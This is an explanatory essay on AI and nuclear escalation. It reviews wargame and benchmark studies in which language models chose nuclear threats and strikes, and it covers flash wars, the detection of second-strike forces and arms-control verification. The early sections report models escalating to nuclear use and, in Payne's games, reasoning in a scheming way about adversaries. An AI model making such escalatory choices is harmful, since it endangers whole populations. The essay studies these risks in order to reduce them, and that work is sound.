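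The accident rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the games. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these escalations as the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, although Payne does explain where the two attacks came from. His finding that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use needs similar care, because it counts every move at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the options above that level are threats.

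### Do other games agree?

Research before Payne's also found that language models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested showed some escalation, and a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models. In the 2024 study, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

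*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that began much more calmly. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. At first the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red's instructions were to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

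This suggests that the objective may matter more than the model. But League and Dawson ran each of the three versions only a few times, and say they cannot identify the cause. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. To separate these explanations, League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in a single scenario while varying the goals and the format of the moves.

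Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training data is the cause. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts rarely reach the public record. If that is right, a model might overestimate a rival's resolve because it has learned from signals designed to make resolve look stronger than it is. League and Dawson's explanation could also be true, since an aggressive objective might bring out what a model has learned from aggressive texts.

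More detailed scenarios have also produced less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports simulations that include a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Each side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, and that use was usually limited. Stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so the results may partly reflect the views in that material.

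The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Payne's rates count whole games, so they are not directly comparable with these. If two players each had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, the chance of at least one use in a 16-turn game, about the average length in Payne's study, would be 48%. Repeated decisions could therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

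### Comparisons with people

None of this shows whether people would have read the same crises better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a game about a standoff between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. An American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

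Both the experts and the models responded differently to the two versions of China, so the models could detect at least a plainly described difference in intent. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. But describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. That would be a serious weakness in software meant to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

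These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did in the early rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation and reasoned little about an adversary, quite unlike the scheming in Payne's games. Newer models have also superseded the three that Payne used, and none of the later studies described here reruns his game.

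### From a game to a military system

A language model playing a president is also very different from the systems that armed forces use. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven, American software that combines sensor data to help commanders find targets. US forces reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Finding targets does not require working out what the enemy's leaders want. A language model advising on a crisis would be closer to the models in Payne's game, but it would have its own instructions, intelligence and tools, and people would decide whether to follow its advice. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic models they tested.

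League and Dawson suggest that a state could predict its adversary better if it knew which model the adversary used. The benchmark results suggest that prediction might still be difficult. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the variation between runs comes from the test, which shuffled the options and used a setting that lets answers vary. A military could choose a setting that makes answers more consistent, but its adversary would need to know that setting, as well as the instructions and intelligence the model had received, to predict the model's advice with much confidence.

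## Whether leaders have time to interpret signals, and which agreements would help

Leaders need time to interpret a rival's moves correctly, and automated forces might not leave them enough. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before people can step in. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

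### Machines answering machines

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and then quickly recovered most of the loss, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Regulators put much of the blame on one large trader's program, which sold about 35,000 E-Minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index) between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while buyers were disappearing. The exchange's software then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased after the pause and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

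Stock markets later introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual shares. Scharre argues in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields have nothing like them, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no way to call a timeout in a war. No authority above states can stop two armies the way an exchange can stop all its traders at once.

Defense One (2015) suggested that keeping a person in charge of autonomous weapons would provide a "human circuit breaker". The flash crash only weakly supports that idea. An automatic pause that applied to everyone helped, but nobody could have assessed the market in the five seconds it lasted.

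Consider an invented exchange in which two opposing systems take turns and each answers in one second. A leader needs ten minutes to learn what has happened and decide what to do, and by then 600 moves have passed. How bad that is depends on how the systems answer. If every reply is 1% more forceful than the one before, the force at the end is

1.01^600 ≈ 390

times what it was at the start. If every reply is 1% weaker, the exchange has faded to almost nothing (0.99^600 ≈ 0.002). Speed magnifies a small tendency in the software before anyone can see which way it runs. It also makes signals stale, since a warning that the leader drafts in response to the first move arrives 600 moves late.

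Physical weapons would slow this down, because missiles take time to arrive and ships run out of them. Cyberattacks face fewer such limits. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, says he thinks cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed and is probably where AI will be adopted fastest and most dangerously. Scharre thinks large-scale war at that speed might be several decades away, but he worries that competition will push armed forces towards it. If one side's machines make bad decisions but make them faster, the other side may feel it has to keep up.

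The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers a little real-world evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that both sides used AI to find and track targets, and that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. One military analysis called the cycle of hiding, finding and firing a "90-second war" that went on for months. The commentary finds no link between AI and the decision to go to war. But people chose to fight that war, and it does not test what happens when two sides' weapons respond to each other without human involvement.

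The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes that armed forces copy the stock market's circuit breakers. A state could do this alone, for example by requiring its systems to wait for a new human order after 20 moves. In the example, force would have grown by only about 22% by then. The pause would end the exchange if the enemy's systems fire only when fired upon, but it would put the state at a disadvantage if they treat a lull as a chance to attack, as Laird feared.

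### Crises that skip levels

Leaders may also misread a crisis that moves slowly. The strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs between a low-level crisis and all-out war. Signalling depends on a similar picture, because a limited step works as a warning only if both sides know that worse steps remain. Rebecca Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that a crisis can instead jump through a "wormhole" from disinformation or a conventional clash to the nuclear level.

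One of her routes involves sensors used for both nuclear and conventional war. During the Cold War, the systems that warned of nuclear attack did little else, so an enemy had no reason to destroy them in a conventional war, and an attack on them would have been an unmistakable sign of a nuclear strike. The United States now uses some of the same systems for both kinds of war, and it may need conventional surveillance to spot hypersonic and cruise missiles that evade its older radars and satellites. An enemy might blind such a sensor simply to win a conventional battle, so an attack on one is no longer a clear sign of a nuclear strike.

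False information can also mislead leaders. In February 2019 India claimed that one of its pilots had shot down a Pakistani F-16, but two American defence officials said a count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing. Hersman suggests that incompatible stories of victory let both governments stop fighting without admitting defeat, but that this kind of peace may be "borrowed time". Each side can enter the next crisis with a mistaken idea of how the last one went. Her evidence here is mostly about social media and party politics, and she treats AI as something that could make the problem worse.

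### Finding the missiles and submarines

AI might also frighten a state into acting before it has interpreted an adversary's signals. Mobile missiles and submarines are useful as second-strike forces because an enemy cannot find them all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could make them easier to find. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms combine the drones' images with other intelligence. Sensors could monitor narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state that expected to lose its missiles might fire them early. It might also move its launchers out of their bases for safety, which an enemy could take for preparations to attack.

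Horowitz doubts that the danger is so great. An attacker that finds a launcher still has to pass on the location and get a weapon there before the launcher moves. It must do this across a whole country at nearly the same moment, while its enemy tries to hide. Submarines are even harder to target, because small underwater drones have limited power and radio works badly under water. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

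Such an attack is demanding. If, hypothetically, a state has 40 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and on average two survive. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to 67%. AI could therefore improve tracking for years without making a first strike attractive, and then a few more percentage points could matter a great deal. The calculation also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', although a good decoy might protect all 40 or a new detection method might expose them all.

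Former US officials disagree about how close that point is. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, says transparent oceans are not close. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, thinks nobody should count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi also says a conventional weapon already circling nearby could hit a mobile missile launcher soon after an order. That would shorten the gap between finding the launcher and destroying it, which weakens Horowitz's point about mobile missiles.

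AI can also help a state hide its forces. Edward Geist's argument about deception, which Lonergan cites, implies that software could make decoys more convincing or feed false patterns to an enemy's sensors. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese wargames have practised ways to "break intelligence", in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other's AI perceives. Such deception may protect second-strike forces, but it also removes one way of reassuring an enemy, because an enemy that cannot tell real launchers from decoys cannot confirm that the real ones have returned to base.

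### How much time a leader has

Scharre and Horowitz agree that AI could give leaders either more time or less. Faster detection of a launch leaves them longer to check the warning and think. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying a nuclear attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that window to less than ten minutes.

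Suppose confirming an attack takes 5 minutes and new software halves that. A leader with 25 minutes in total gains little, because the time left to decide rises from 20 minutes to 22.5. For a leader with 8 minutes, it rises from 3 to 5.5. The software is most valuable when time is shortest, which is also when people have the least chance to catch its false alarms.

Horowitz wrote about the dangers of speed in "When Speed Kills" (2019). In the 2026 article, he again accepts that fear of a very fast conventional defeat could tempt a state to launch on warning or to let subordinates launch. He replies mainly that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control, so both have strong reasons not to automate carelessly. He expects the worst errors early on, when people trust a new technology more than they should. Later, they may trust it too little and ignore good warnings.

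Horowitz argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. A confident state gains little from risky automation. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted, and Russia has already announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test this theory. The theory also suggests that surveillance could do harm even without making a first strike possible, because a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed would have the same reason to automate.

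### What "human control" means in different capitals

Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. McGuire says it would be "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command systems, because he expects AI to help greatly with early warning. Vaddi raises a harder future case in which a president approves one overall plan and autonomous weapons then carry out individual strikes under it. A person would have made the decision, but perhaps without knowing about each target.

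Chinese military writers have discussed a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. China's armed forces call their programme for adopting AI "intelligentization". According to AI Frontiers, it includes decision aids, drone swarms and a network joining sensors to weapons, and is intended partly to let Beijing steer operations more closely. The chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has authority over nuclear weapons. In China, "human control" may therefore mean that machines follow the top leadership's orders, whereas Americans often mean that a responsible person supervises the weapon. A Chinese drone following central orders with no officer nearby could count as under human control in China but still alarm an American captain.

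This account of Chinese thinking comes from an English-language commentary, which cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces. None of the requests involved nuclear decisions, which is somewhat reassuring, though a government might not advertise such a project.

Analysts also disagree about whether autocrats in general would hand decisions to machines. Horowitz thinks rulers who distrust their soldiers may welcome software that cannot disobey, and McGuire explains Russia's dead hand in a similar way. AI Frontiers argues that such rulers are the least likely to give away an important decision. Both views could be true of the same ruler, who might refuse any machine that could overrule him while he lives but still want one that would carry out his orders after his death.

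### Which agreement would repair which fault

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers automated nuclear launch but not warning systems, advice or conventional forces. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. AI Frontiers adds that the promise was easy to make because neither leader would have considered handing the decision to AI.

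A promise that requires no sacrifice is a weak signal, but it can still be true, and officials can build on it. The larger problem is limited participation. Horowitz lists France, Britain, the United States and China as having made such commitments, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter. He also expects states that fear for their nuclear forces to be the least willing to sign, so a pledge may attract mainly the countries where it is least needed.

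The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, sets out general principles that address careless design and use. Sixty countries had endorsed it by spring 2026. It might reduce accidents, but it doesn't help a captain interpret a drone he encounters. In 2024, Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* described the American approach as a coalition built around longtime allies, but Washington most needs to read signals from other countries.

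An autonomous incidents agreement would address accidents that look deliberate to the other side, as every accident did to the opposing models in Payne's simulation. Horowitz models it on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other of problems. Notice helps most if it comes before any damage, because it cannot then be an excuse. A government that has reported malfunctions in calm times, including embarrassing ones, is also more likely to be believed in a crisis. The agreement was still a proposal in Horowitz's 2026 article.

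Other proposals concern how uncrewed systems behave when they meet crewed ones. Existing rules suit uncrewed systems badly because some, for instance, require a constant lookout, which a vessel with nobody aboard cannot provide. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Thomas Shugart, recommends standard signals, radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, possible exclusion zones for armed ones, and a way to show that an operator has lost control. Shugart would start with a declaration by the United States and its allies and then seek to amend existing agreements with China. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization was planning voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028.

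The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, tried out these ideas with Stanford's Hoover Institution in a tabletop exercise set six years ahead in the South China Sea. In the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. According to Breaking Defense, the experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the safety rules even if China refused or broke them.

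Shugart argued that the United States would give up little by doing this, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. It would also put pressure on China and remove one side's contribution to the confusion. Signals would be easier to read too, because if American drones normally keep their distance, an observer has reason to think that a close approach means something. However, the exercise gives the judgement of a group of experts and does not measure how many incidents the rules would prevent.

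Experience with older agreements suggests that new ones would have a modest effect. CNAS notes that the 1972 agreement reduced collisions between American and Soviet ships without ending them. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and their soldiers still killed each other there with fists and clubs in 2020, though the agreement may have kept the fight from being worse. Rules also do little against a state that wants a confrontation, and Shugart expects that in a serious crisis one or both sides might drop the rules he proposes. His proposals let either side suspend most of the measures at any time. A suspension would itself be a signal, and an opponent might take it for the start of an attack.

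None of these measures would slow an exchange between machines. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but does not know how anyone would apply one. AI Frontiers instead favors restricting hypersonic missiles, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

### Checking a promise about software

The main advantage of older arms control was that inspectors could count weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can show that software will never fire first. Even if inspectors could examine a program, its owner could replace it the next day.

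Shugart proposes promises about conduct instead. Other navies can see a drone's position, speed, lights and markings, hear what it broadcasts, and sometimes tell whether it is armed. They cannot readily tell whether software or a distant pilot is steering it, or when it would open fire. An agreement on what navies can observe gives each side less reason for suspicion. Yet CNAS also recommends a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, even though it lists the presence of such weapons among the things that are hard to verify. The ban would be the only measure that neither side could suspend.

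Checking conduct has limits as well. Months of good behaviour are evidence about the software running at the time, and a new version or a wartime setting may act differently. China is also wary of verification in general. According to CNAS, it tends to think inspections favour the stronger side and that trust has to come first, while Western governments usually hope inspections will create trust.

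Western governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, advises the alliance to "deter by ambiguity" and keep its sensitive AI unexplainable to adversaries. NATO could still follow Shugart's rules, because a drone can show its lights and keep its distance without revealing how it recognises a target. But keeping secret when the drone will shoot would conflict with Sacks's blockade, which is stable only if an adversary knows this.
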